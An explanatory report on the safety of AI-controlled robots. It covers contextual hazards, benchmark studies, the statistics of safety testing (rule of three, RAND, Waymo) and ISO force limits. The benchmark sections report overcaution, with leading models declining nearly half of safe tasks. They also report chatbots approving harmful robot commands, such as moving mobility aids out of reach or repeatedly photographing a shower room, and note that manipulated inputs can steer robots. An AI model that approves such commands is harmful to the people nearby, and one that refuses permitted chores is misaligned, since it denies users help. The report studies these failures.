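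## Dangers that depend on context

A robot that puts a bottle of pills in a high cupboard is doing something sensible if a toddler is visiting, but it could be dangerous if the pills' owner needs them that night and can't reach the shelf. The robot's movement is the same in both cases, so measuring its force or speed wouldn't distinguish them.

Contextual safety, which some papers call semantic safety, depends on what an action means in its setting and not only on its force or speed. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, describe it as a mass of common-sense rules that nobody could list in full. Their examples include keeping soft toys off a hot stove and not serving peanuts to someone with a nut allergy. Ravichadran, Snyder and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*,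 point out that a robot may also need to move down the same hallway differently when the hallway is crowded, when it is empty and during an emergency.

### Why avoiding collisions and refusing requests are not enough

Barez gives the example of pouring boiling water from a kettle. The tilt, the flow and the path of the arm are the same whether the water lands in a mug or on a child's hand.

Collision avoidance might not prevent the second outcome. It uses positions and speeds to keep the robot's body from hitting people and objects, but the arm and kettle could stay half a metre from the child while the water scalds them. An engineer could add a rule about hot liquids and hands, but the robot would also need rules for bleach, knives and lit candles. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, a 2026 position paper, separates action safety,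 which concerns physical limits, from decision safety, which concerns whether an action suits the situation. Pouring the water on the child would be an unsafe decision even if the arm stayed within all its physical limits.

Refusing dangerous requests doesn't solve the problem either. Barez calls chatbot safety "absolute", because a chatbot should not give anyone a recipe for a bomb. But a robot asked to "pour the water" would be useless in a kitchen if it always refused, and would eventually scald someone if it always obeyed. The request may also be harmless when the robot accepts it and become dangerous two seconds later, when the child reaches for the mug.

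### Knives and walking frames

A kitchen robot should hand a knife to a cook, handle first, but not to a toddler. A person can judge these cases easily, but many cases between them are harder. Age alone doesn't settle whether the robot should hand a knife to a nine-year-old who is learning to chop carrots with a parent watching, or to an adult who cooks every day but is in the middle of a violent argument.

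Fixed rules tend to go wrong when the danger depends on context. Sermanet and colleagues connected a model to a video call and gave it written rules for checking instructions. The model correctly allowed cutting a banana with a knife and rejected using the knife on a hand. In another trial, it rejected cutting a banana because one of the rules protected fragile items.

Taking away a walking frame to clean it is harder still. It is an ordinary chore if the owner has agreed, is sitting comfortably and gets the frame back in ten minutes. But if the robot leaves the frame to dry in another room, an owner who needs the toilet may be stranded or fall. No camera can show whether the owner agreed or when they will next want to get up. The robot can ask, but someone with dementia may say yes and then forget. Better vision would therefore help much more with the kettle than with the frame. A cautious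 robot might wait until the owner is in bed, or leave a spare frame within reach.

### Whether chatbot safety training carries over to robots

Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues argue in *Beyond alignment* (*Science Robotics*, 2026) that the safety training developers give chatbots is not enough for robots. They reason that chatbots have mostly learned to refuse requests that are harmful in almost any situation, but whether a robot's action is harmful often depends on its surroundings. Because learning to refuse does not teach a model to judge those surroundings, they conclude that a model that is safe as a chatbot may be unsafe in control of a robot.

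Chatbots also need some judgement of context. A good chatbot should answer a question about a lethal dose differently when it comes from a nurse checking a prescription than when it comes from someone in despair. However, most of the clues a chatbot uses are in the conversation, while a robot has to look for clues in its surroundings.

Some robot actions are wrong everywhere, but most household chores are safe or dangerous depending on the surroundings. George Pappas, the paper's senior author, says in GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) that a robot has to recognise when a reasonable request becomes dangerous "because of what's in the room".

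The last step is the most doubtful, because it is a prediction about what models learn. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025) supports it by noting that existing safety training focuses mainly on generating text. But a model could learn a general concern for people's safety from text and apply it in a kitchen. Stronger language models can also explain why nobody should pour boiling water on a child, so perhaps they already know enough about the world to judge such cases without special training.

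Sermanet and colleagues reply to a version of this objection by arguing that models differ in what they have learned. The small, fast models that suit robots may lack the safety knowledge of large ones. A large model may also fail to apply a fact it has learned when it processes a real scene. Robey and colleagues propose adding explicit rules, checks at several stages and training on safety data. They also warn that manipulated inputs can lead AI-controlled robots to carry out harmful acts.

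### The commands that chatbots approved

The best-known test of whether language models approve harmful robot commands used chatbots from December 2023. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) told each chatbot that it controlled a robot with arms and that it received accurate descriptions of what the robot saw. They then listed 31 harmful tasks, mixed with ordinary chores such as making coffee, and asked whether each was acceptable and how difficult it would be, but did not have a robot carry any of them out.

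| Chatbot | Harmful tasks rated acceptable |
|---|---|
| HuggingChat (Llama 2) | 10 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 8 |
| Gemini | 3 |
| Copilot (GPT-4) | 1 |

All four chatbots approved moving people's mobility aids out of their reach, with no mention of permission, which Azeem and colleagues consider essential. The chatbots were better at rejecting a crime when it was named than when it was described. All four rejected "sexual predation", but ChatGPT and HuggingChat accepted an instruction to photograph a shower room every 15 minutes. This supports Robey and colleagues' worry, because people who give a robot harmful instructions will rarely label them as crimes.

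Azeem and colleagues count a model as unsafe if it fails even once, much as engineers would ground a new aircraft after a critical part failed in an early test. That is a reasonable standard for releasing a general-purpose robot, but the study provides little evidence of how often failures would occur, because each chatbot answered each version of the questions only once. The study also counts the harmful tasks each model rated "feasible", from 4 for Copilot to 17 for ChatGPT. This count is less convincing, because a model that rates poisoning someone as feasible may be correct that a robot could physically do it.

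Some of the tasks are also ambiguous. In one, the robot brings someone a photo and says everything will be safe if they pay $200. Azeem and colleagues intended this as blackmail, but acknowledge it could be an ordinary sale in an art gallery.

Context includes facts about people, which models can also misuse. In another part of the study, GPT-3.5 chose which of two people a robot should ask for help. It nearly always preferred a non-disabled person to a disabled one, whether the task was carrying a heavy box or cooking dinner. The model showed the same preference whatever the disability was, including disabilities that don't make it harder to carry a box.

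The study appeared in a journal in November 2025, when the chatbots were almost two years old. Lindahl (2025) reports that the researchers concluded popular language models "are currently unsafe" for general-purpose robots. The results can't show this for the models of 2025, let alone those of late 2026. Even among the four chatbots, the one running GPT-4 made far fewer mistakes than the one running GPT-3.5.

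### Google DeepMind's ASIMOV tests

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks give a better idea of how later models perform. For the first version, Sermanet and colleagues turned reports of real injuries from US hospitals into short written situations with instructions, such as slicing carrots without the slicer's guard. They also used AI to add hazards to photographs of homes and offices, such as a chainsaw on a table. Picking up the chainsaw to cut off a table leg might be right for a demolition robot but wrong for a robot butler clearing the dishes.

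Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with human judgements on 89.7% of the written injury cases, and GPT-4 Turbo on 90.6%. Guessing would have scored about 50%. Gemini scored 83.6% across the whole benchmark, which also included images and ethical dilemmas. Many of the image questions could be answered from the words alone, so Sermanet and colleagues wrote another set that required looking at the image, such as whether to "place finger under this".

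*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder test, ASIMOV-2.0, with 319 written scenarios, 287 short generated videos and 164 images paired with a robot's physical limits. In one scenario, a three-year-old has one of his grandmother's pills in his mouth. The model has to identify the likely injury, how severe it would be, and whether telling the grandmother would reduce the danger.

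GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the type of injury in 92.3% of written scenarios on average. They did worse at judging how an action would affect the danger, where the top models scored 74%. They also often missed dangers in video that they could recognise in text. Claude's accuracy at recognising risks was 27% lower on video than on text, and GPT-5's was 40% lower, while Gemini's fell less.

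Models had even more trouble with the limits of a particular robot. Jindal and colleagues gave each model a rule, such as a maximum weight or a type of gripper, and asked it to point to objects the robot could safely handle. The models broke the rule in 38.6% to 75% of cases. People have little reason to write down which saucepans will twist out of a simple clamp, so models may learn this poorly from internet text.

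Smaller models generally scored lower, as Sermanet and colleagues had feared. GPT-5 Mini was 20% less accurate than GPT-5 at identifying the type of injury. Letting models reason for longer improved their results on the robot rules, especially for small models, but a robot may not have time for this while it is doing something like holding a kettle.

Google DeepMind reports progress since then. According to Labellerr's *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6*, Google DeepMind's robotics models improved on Gemini 3.0 Flash by 6% in written injury scenarios and 10% in videos. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that the next version, released in July 2026, did better than its predecessor and other leading models at following physical limits and noticing people nearby. Google DeepMind ran these tests on its own products. Noticing a nearby person is also only part of contextual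 safety, since a robot may need to hand that person a cup.

### EmbodiSafety and excessive caution

A robot can also fail by being too careful. A robot that won't pour tea for anyone prevents scalds but is no use to someone who can't lift a kettle, and its owner may switch off the safeguards. A test that only counts how often a robot approves harmful requests would give this robot a perfect score.

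Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiSafety*, designed a benchmark that penalises both kinds of mistake. It has 1,092 tasks with a single image and 540 with a sequence of two to eight images showing a job in progress. For a single image, the model can go ahead, refuse, ask a question, or continue with precautions. For a sequence, it can also try to recover from a failure or call a human.

An answer counts as fully correct only if the model chooses the right type of response, identifies the danger and proposes a suitable next action. If someone asks for a knife, for example, the model has to identify that the blade is pointing at them and tell the robot to turn it round, rather than just say "be careful".

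The table gives results for six of the 16 models that Cui and colleagues compared. "Needless caution" is the share of safe tasks on which the model did something other than go ahead.

| Model | Fully correct, single images | Fully correct, sequences | Needless caution, single images | Needless caution, sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1% | 61.5% | 49.2% | 42.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 55.8% | 57.2% | 41.7% | 26.3% |
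| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 51.5% | 52.8% | 47.0% | 31.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.5% | 60.9% | 52.7% | 36.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40.8% | 37.0% | 75.4% | 52.6% |
| RoboBrain 2.0 (7B) | 19.6% | 9.6% | 26.1% | 1.8% |

Newer models mostly do better. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the leading models in Jindal's 2025 test, and Claude Opus 5.5 beat it here by 15 percentage points on single images and 24 on sequences. However, the older GPT-5.5 did better than GPT-6 Astra on sequences.

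The leading models have almost stopped approving plainly harmful requests. Claude Opus 5.5 approved none, and GPT-6 Astra approved 0.4% with single images and 1.3% in sequences. The chatbots of 2023 approved far more, although the two studies used different tasks. RoboBrain 2.0, a smaller model built for robots, went ahead with 83.5% of harmful requests in sequences. A developer who chooses a model for its speed or knowledge of robotics may therefore lose much of the safety of the largest general models.

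The leading models now struggle mainly to tell safe tasks from risky ones. Claude Opus 5.5 held back on nearly half of the safe single-image tasks. Software agents can have the same problem. *AgentBoundary* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 behaved safely on 99.5% of forbidden computer tasks that looked routine, but completed only 28.7% of permitted tasks that looked risky. These results fit Robey and colleagues' view that learning to refuse differs from learning to judge a situation.

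A model may identify a danger but propose the wrong way to handle it. In sequences that called for precautions, when GPT-6 Astra chose the right response and identified the danger, its proposed handling was wrong in 27.1% of cases, compared with 20.2% for Claude.

People do considerably better than Claude Opus 5.5 at choosing the type of response. Three experts labelled a sample without seeing the official answers, and their majority verdict matched those answers 94% of the time for single images and 92% for sequences. Claude Opus 5.5 chose the right type about 72% of the time for both.

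The benchmark may slightly overstate the models' ability. When a task called for several precautions, a model could pass by naming half of them. GPT-5.6 Sol also got 32.3% of the single-image tasks fully right from the instruction alone, compared with 50.3% with the image, so much of its score did not depend on seeing the scene. All the images came from AI-generated video, so models might do better or worse with images from a real robot's cameras.

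### Recognising a danger and avoiding it

ASIMOV-2.0 and EmbodiSafety test models' responses to pictures and descriptions. A robot pouring from a kettle has to detect a child's hand, predict that the hand will enter the stream, decide to stop, and tilt the kettle back before the water lands. A model that answers every written question about scalds correctly could still fail at any of these steps.

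Even a model that recognises a danger could do so too late to prevent an injury. Jindal and colleagues asked models to find the last moment in each video when a robot could have prevented an injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers were off by 0.75 seconds on average. If a kettle pours 50 millilitres a second, stopping 0.75 seconds late puts nearly 40 millilitres of boiling water on a child's hand. Hansen and Xu report an average error of 0.96 seconds for Gemini Robotics ER 2 on a different test of finding key moments, such as when to stop pouring coffee. The robot also needs time to move after the model produces its answer.

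The model that can identify a danger may not be the one that moves the arm. In Google DeepMind's system, a reasoning model plans the task and a VLA carries out the movements. The reasoning model may have learned that the knife should point away from people, but the VLA learned its movements from demonstrations, which contain hardly any examples of harm. A robot that uses a single VLA for everything has a similar problem, because training the VLA to copy movements doesn't ensure that it will apply what it learned from text about knives.

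Tests of movement show that a robot can complete a task and still behave unsafely. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes SafeVLA-Bench, which checks simulated robots against safety rules throughout a task. Models that completed more than 90% of their tabletop tasks still behaved unsafely in 18–28% of attempts. In a set of simulated kitchen tasks, 38–56% of the successful attempts broke at least one safety rule. For example, a robot might put a coffee pot on the burner but hit another object on the way. These mistakes would not show up in a success rate or in a written test of common sense. Some of them are ordinary collisions, however, and breaking a rule in simulation doesn't mean someone would have been hurt.

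General models have also had trouble controlling movement themselves. *When the World Is the Test Suite* cites an evaluation in which a leading model directly controlled a robot's gripper. The researchers stopped the tests on the real robot after unsafe actions damaged the hardware.

Google DeepMind has started to test how well a robot's safety judgements control its movements. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduces ASIMOV-Agentic, which measures whether the planning model blocks unsafe actions by the VLA and asks a person for help when it is unsure. In another of the company's tests, the planner stopped a humanoid when a person came near and let it resume once the area was clear. Stopping for anyone nearby only requires the robot to detect a person, whereas a robot pouring tea for someone at the table has to keep working beside them and stop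 only if a hand moves under the spout.

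## How much testing it takes to show that a robot is safe

Suppose a company has 10,000 household robots, each doing 100 tasks a day with a success rate of 99.9%. The fleet does a million tasks a day, and 1,000 of them fail. If one failure in a thousand injures somebody, the robots injure one person a day.

Raising the success rate may not reduce the number of injuries. Suppose engineers eliminate 900 of the 1,000 daily failures, all of them missed grasps that hurt no one. The success rate rises to 99.99%, but the fleet still injures one person a day. The calculation also leaves out people who get hurt while the robot completes its task. A company therefore has to measure the harm rate separately, which takes far more testing because injuries are much rarer than failures.

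### Whether the market will remove rare harms

The Physical AI Safety Institute expects makers to fix frequent failures before they sell a robot, because few people would buy a household robot that often drops plates. The Institute worries more about robots that do very well in tests and then cause unexpected harm in use.

Owners would find it hard to tell how dangerous their robot is. In the fleet above, each owner sees about 37 failures a year but has less than a 4% chance of seeing an injury. The maker can learn much more by collecting reports from every home, but it has to sell a lot of robots first. If it runs a trial with 20 robots for 90 days, they do 180,000 tasks. With a robot that injures someone once in a million tasks, there is an 84% chance that nobody gets hurt during the trial, and the company could then expand in good faith.

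Rare harms can still seriously damage a company once the public knows about them. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) notes that two notorious crashes, one involving Cruise and the other an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018, were enough to shut down driverless programmes. Other companies therefore have a strong reason to prevent such accidents, even if most customers would never experience one. The Institute replies that unclear liability and software that can change at any time make it harder for customers to demand safety. Its argument is strongest for the period before the first serious accident, when the market has no accident to react to.

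### The rule of three

To find out how many trials it takes to show that harm is rare, let *p* be the probability that a trial ends in failure. If *p* is the same every time and the trials are independent, the probability of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

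*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, for example, the upper bound is 1%. A robot with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of completing all 300 without a failure. This doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the robot's failure rate is below 1%, because that probability also depends on what we knew about the robot beforehand.

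Generalist has published runs in which GEN-1 repeated a task many times without human intervention. The rule gives these upper bounds:

| Task | Times in a row | 95% upper bound on failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts | 86 | 3.5% |
| Packing phones | 100 | 3% |
| Folding boxes | 200 | 1.5% |
| Packing blocks | 1,800 | 0.17% |

These bounds apply only to failures that needed a person to step in. Some of the boxes may still have been folded badly. At the 99% success rate that Generalist gives for this task, a robot would have only a 13% chance of folding 200 boxes without a failure.

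Showing that a robot injures someone less than once in a million tasks would take about three million trials without an injury. GEN-1 folds a box in about 12 seconds, so one robot would have to fold boxes nonstop for nearly 14 months. If the robot injured one person during the test, it would need about 4.7 million trials in total.

A robot also has to be much safer than the target to have a good chance of passing. A robot that just meets a target of one injury per million tasks has only a 5% chance of completing three million without an injury. For a robot that averages one injury per ten million tasks, the chance is 74%.

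### Why a clean run can prove less than it seems to

The rule of three assumes that the tester decided in advance which trials to count. Suppose a robot fails to fold 3% of shirts. It has a 7% chance of folding 86 in a row. If its maker films 20 runs of 86 shirts and publishes the best one, there is a 78% chance that the published run is perfect. Generalist doesn't explain how it chose its runs, so the bounds in the table are probably too favourable.

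Trials in one room also prove less than the same number in different rooms. A robot that packs 1,800 blocks on one table has been tested with only one kind of lighting, one table height and perhaps one kind of block. If some kitchens have a glass table that the robot can't detect, another thousand trials on a wooden table won't reveal the problem. For faults that depend on the room, 1,800 trials in one room count as a single trial. Tests without a failure in 30 randomly chosen homes would at least suggest that such faults occur in no more than about 10% of homes.

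If nobody comes near the robot during a test, the test provides almost no evidence about how often the robot would hit someone. A useful safety test has to include the hazards of normal use, such as someone reaching across a counter while the robot is working.

### RAND's calculation for driverless cars

Driverless cars are the best-studied case, partly because their safety can be compared with that of human drivers. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, calculated how far the cars would have to drive to show that they are safe. The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that their rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover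 that distance.

Showing an improvement takes much longer. The table gives the miles needed at 95% confidence.

| What the miles would show | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than that of human drivers, if there are no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The cars' rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| Rate 20% lower than that of human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million |

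The last row comes from the formula

*n* = *λ*₁ · ((1.645 + 0.842) / (*λ*₀ − *λ*₁))²

where *λ*₀ is the human rate per mile and *λ*₁ is the driverless rate. The number 1.645 sets the confidence at 95%, and 0.842 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Because the formula squares the difference between the rates, small improvements take an enormous amount of driving to confirm. For a 5% reduction in deaths, Kalra and Paddock get 215 billion miles. They conclude that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" before releasing the cars, and recommend combining road tests with simulation and other methods.

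*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that estimates like these use the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. The objection doesn't apply to the 275-million-mile estimate, which comes from an exact formula, and it matters little for the 11-billion-mile estimate, because there would be about 99 deaths over that distance. It matters more for cars that are far safer than human drivers, because they could show this after fewer miles and only a handful of crashes.

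### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly the distance in RAND's first calculation. Nearly all of these miles were in ordinary service, so they don't contradict RAND's conclusion about testing before release. Waymo reports that its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

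Waymo built the human baseline from police crash records and mileage figures for the counties where it operates, including only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways. It counted crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because counting crashes would have been unfair to its own cars. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A Waymo car that hits somebody else's car after 100 miles has done no worse than either of them, but a count of crashes per mile would make it look twice as dangerous.

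Waymo also raised the human injury rate, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. It gave more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since busy districts tend to have more crashes.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human baseline, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
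| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The correction for unreported crashes is uncertain because it comes from a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that reporting may differ between cities. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's would still be lower, by about 74%.

Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) dealt with the reporting problem by removing minor crashes from the driverless-car data and leaving the police figures for human drivers unchanged. They read descriptions of crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Only 22% of the 736 crashes in their sample met this test, even when they included doubtful cases. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's driverless cars had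 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. Their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

The agreement on injuries is reassuring because the two methods make different assumptions, although both rely on Waymo's own mileage figures. The difference in police-reportable crashes varied by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and, on a small sample, 4% higher in Austin. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40% less often. Differences in reporting would be unlikely to produce such an uneven pattern, so better driving probably explains much of the reduction in crashes.

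Empty cars account for some of the difference in injuries, because they have no occupants to hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that, among fairly serious crashes, 28% of driverless cars' crashes caused an injury, compared with 66% of human-driven cars' crashes. When the driverless cars had passengers, the share was 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes with airbag deployments have fallen by as much as injury crashes. This is good evidence that the cars also have fewer violent collisions.

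The human baseline includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. It is the right baseline for estimating what happens when Waymo's cars replace average drivers, but it can't show that the cars are safer than a sober, attentive driver. Waymo says nobody has the mileage data to calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers. The baseline also doesn't cover freeways or snow.

### What Waymo's miles can't yet say about deaths

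Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result. At the national rate that RAND used, human drivers would have about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. Even no deaths over that distance would barely be enough to show that Waymo's rate is no higher than the national one. With one death, Waymo would need about 435 million miles to show this. The national rate is only a rough guide because it includes freeways and country roads.

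Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the reports on driverless vehicles from 2021 to 2024. But at the national rate, we would expect only about half a death in Waymo's 50 million miles, so this is weak evidence of safety.

The 95% reduction in crashes with serious injuries or deaths makes a lower death rate likely, since many of the same kinds of collision cause both, but it doesn't show how much lower the rate is. A car could avoid most crashes that cause serious injuries and still have a rare fault that kills people, such as failing to detect a pedestrian lying in the road.

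Household robots have no comparable human baseline. Police and insurers record car crashes, but nobody counts how often washing a cup leads to a scald. A robot maker would have to collect such figures or choose an acceptable harm rate some other way.

### Testing in simulators

A simulator can present dangerous situations as often as the tester wants. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced each driver with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This provides some evidence about deaths without waiting for them to happen, but it covers only crashes that human drivers have had, and driverless cars may have fatal crashes of other kinds.

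To turn such tests into a harm rate, engineers can split the rate into two parts:

harm rate = probability of the dangerous situation × probability of harm in that situation

Suppose a child reaches under the kettle once in every 10,000 times a robot pours. Waiting for this to happen by chance would waste nearly all the trials, so testers make the simulated child reach every time. If the robot scalds the child in two of 1,000 such trials, the estimated harm rate is one in five million pours. The calculation depends on how often children actually reach under kettles, which a simulator can't show. It also leaves out any danger the testers didn't think to simulate.

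*TeraSim* (2025) puts driving software into simulated traffic meant to behave like real traffic, and measures how often it crashes. In about 6,000 test runs, the planning software of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, crashed about once every 240 miles, roughly 2,000 times the rate given for an average human driver. The software received perfect information about the surrounding traffic, so the result doesn't include mistakes in detecting other cars. The simulator would have to be badly wrong to produce such a large gap by itself, but a much smaller error could hide or create the 20% difference that RAND considered.

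A learned world model can replace the hand-built simulator. Developers train it on recordings to predict what a robot's cameras will show after each action. To test a robot, they give the world model a starting image. The robot's own model outputs an action, the world model predicts the next image, and the cycle repeats without moving a real robot. Engineers don't have to describe the shape and weight of every object, and they can start from a photograph of a real kitchen.

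Small errors in a world model's predicted images can build up over a long task, and a realistic video can still be physically wrong. The greater problem for safety is that the recordings used to train the model contain few accidents. If they rarely show a glass breaking, the model may predict that a glass survives a grip that would crush it, so the robot would pass a test it should have failed.

### Correcting a simulator with real trials

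Engineers can correct some of a simulator's error by repeating a sample of its trials on a real robot. Suppose the robot fails 5% of 10,000 simulated tasks. The engineers choose 100 of these at random and set up the same objects in the same positions in a real room. The simulated robot failed six of the 100, while the real one fails the same six and three others. The simulator has therefore missed failures in 3% of the paired trials, and the corrected failure rate is

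5% + (9% − 6%) = 8%

The 100 real trials alone would give an estimate of 9%, with a margin of error of about 5.6 percentage points. The combined estimate has a margin of about 3.4 points. Matching that without the simulator would take nearly 280 real trials. The gain depends on the real and simulated robots failing at the same tasks, and the simulator adds almost nothing if their failures are barely related.

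Combining real and simulated trials works much better for common failures than for rare injuries. If nobody gets hurt in 100 real trials, the injury rate could still be as high as 3% by the rule of three, however many clean trials the simulator adds. Showing a rate below one in a million this way would again require millions of real trials.

Engineers can learn more from each real trial by measuring a quantity that varies between trials, such as how hard the gripper squeezes or how far the arm travels before it stops. A hundred trials with a force sensor could show that the simulator consistently underestimates grip force by two newtons. The engineers could correct for that, but they would still be assuming that the error stays about the same in situations they haven't tested.

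### Evidence after a software update

Test results can go out of date when a company retrains a robot's model. Unless the company has other evidence that the new version is as safe as the old one, its three million clean trials no longer count and it has to start again.

Waymo's 271.3 million miles cover many software releases. The company pools them because dividing the miles by release would leave too few crashes to compare, and says recent driving makes up a larger share of the total. It doesn't use the comparison to approve new releases, which go through separate tests. Pooling is a sensible way to estimate the effect of the service so far, but a bad new release could go unnoticed in the pooled data for a while because earlier releases had good records.

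How long a decline in safety stays hidden depends on the type of harm. Suppose each release drives 10 million miles before the next one replaces it. A release that had become as dangerous as the human drivers in Waymo's comparison would have about 38 crashes with injuries, compared with seven at Waymo's average rate, so the decline would be easy to detect. But the release would have only about two crashes with a serious injury or death, and a 12% chance of having none. Ten million miles would provide almost no information about the rate of deaths alone.

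A company can keep some of its old evidence if it can show where the new version behaves differently. For example, if the two versions act identically in 99% of situations, the old trials still apply to those, and new testing can concentrate on the other 1%. If the new version completes 30,000 trials in that 1% without injuring anyone, the upper bound on its harm rate in those situations is one in 10,000. Since they make up only 1% of the robot's work, they add at most about one injury per million tasks. Starting again would take 100 times as many trials to show the same thing.

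Learned models rarely divide so neatly, because retraining tends to change nearly every movement slightly. Engineers would have to decide which changes are too small to matter, and even a slightly looser grip could make the robot drop a wet glass. Comparing the two versions on old recordings can also miss problems, because the recordings contain only situations that the old version got into. The new version might carry a pan by a different route and meet people the old one never came near. If a robot kept learning while it worked, which the Physical AI Safety Institute considers possible, its software could change before the company had finished testing it.

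## Limits on force, speed and distance

Engineers can avoid some of this testing by building a robot that can do little harm whatever its model commands. If a gripper's motor can push with at most 30 newtons, about the weight of a 3 kg bag, no command can make it push harder. That limit still holds after developers retrain the model, so the evidence for it stays valid. A fence around a factory robot also limits harm whatever the model commands, but a robot that shares a room with people needs limits on its body and movements.

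### Force limits for each part of the body

The best-known limits come from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 international technical specification for robots that work close to people. It describes four ways to work safely: the robot can stop when someone enters its workspace, a person can guide it by hand, it can adjust its speed to its distance from people, or it can limit the force of any contact (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023, *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066*). The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, includes the contact limits unchanged.

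The limits are based largely on pain. According to Zanella and colleagues, researchers at the University of Mainz measured how much slowly applied pressure 100 healthy adults could take at 29 places on the body before it hurt. Pain usually starts well before injury, so the limits are cautious for people like the volunteers, but they may not be cautious enough for a toddler or a frail 90-year-old.

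A force limit leads to a speed limit. In the collision model described earlier, flesh acts as a spring and absorbs the energy ½*μv*², where *v* is the speed of approach and *μ* = *m*ᵣ*m*ₕ/(*m*ᵣ + *m*ₕ) combines the effective masses of the robot and the body part. A spring of stiffness *k* that pushes back with force *F* stores *F*²/2*k*. Setting the two equal gives the highest safe speed:

*v* = *F*/√(*μk*)

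The table combines the specification's values for force and stiffness with average speed limits that Zanella and colleagues calculated for the Franka Panda, a common research arm, when it is holding nothing. The speed limits are for brief contacts in which the person can recoil. For contacts shorter than half a second, the specification doubles the force limits, except those for the face and skull.

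| Body part | Force limit, sustained contact | Stiffness | Average speed limit, brief contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | 75 N/mm | 0.22 m/s |
| Skull and forehead | 130 N | 150 N/mm | 0.28 m/s |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 10 N/mm | 1.74 m/s |
| Forearm and wrist | 160 N | 40 N/mm | 1.69 m/s |
| Thigh and knee | 220 N | 50 N/mm | 1.54 m/s |
| Lower leg | 130 N | 60 N/mm | 0.83 m/s |

The abdomen has a lower force limit than the forehead, but a robot arm can approach it about six times as fast. This is mostly because the abdomen is soft and slows the arm over a longer distance.

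### Light and yielding bodies

A lighter robot can move faster within the same force limit, and its advantage is greater when the person cannot recoil. Under the specification's rule of thumb, a robot's effective mass is its load plus half the mass of its moving parts. This gives about 5.5 kg for the Franka arm and 64 kg for a 129 kg humanoid with its whole body moving. If the robot hits the face of someone free to recoil, the formula gives similar speed limits of 0.15 m/s for the arm and 0.12 m/s for the humanoid. If the person's head is against a wall, the formula uses only the robot's effective mass, and the limits fall to 0.10 m/s for the arm and 0.03 m/s for the humanoid.

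Zanella and colleagues argue that the specification may allow speeds that are too high, especially for the neck, arms and hands, because its model assumes the body part can recoil even when the person is trapped.

Designers can also make the robot softer. Rounded edges and padding spread the force over a larger area, and springs in the joints absorb some of the impact. If pressure limits the robot's speed, doubling the contact area from one to two square centimetres doubles the safe speed. But the speeds in the table don't apply when the gripper holds a sharp object such as a fork, so an arm that can safely hand out towels may be dangerous when it hands out scissors. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 takes account of this by treating only a particular application as collaborative, never the robot by itself.

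Software can make a robot arm respond to a push as if it had less mass. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi designed a controller that does this, and in simulation it let two arms work faster within the limits. The method depends on the motors and sensors working properly, while an arm built from light materials remains light even if its computer crashes.

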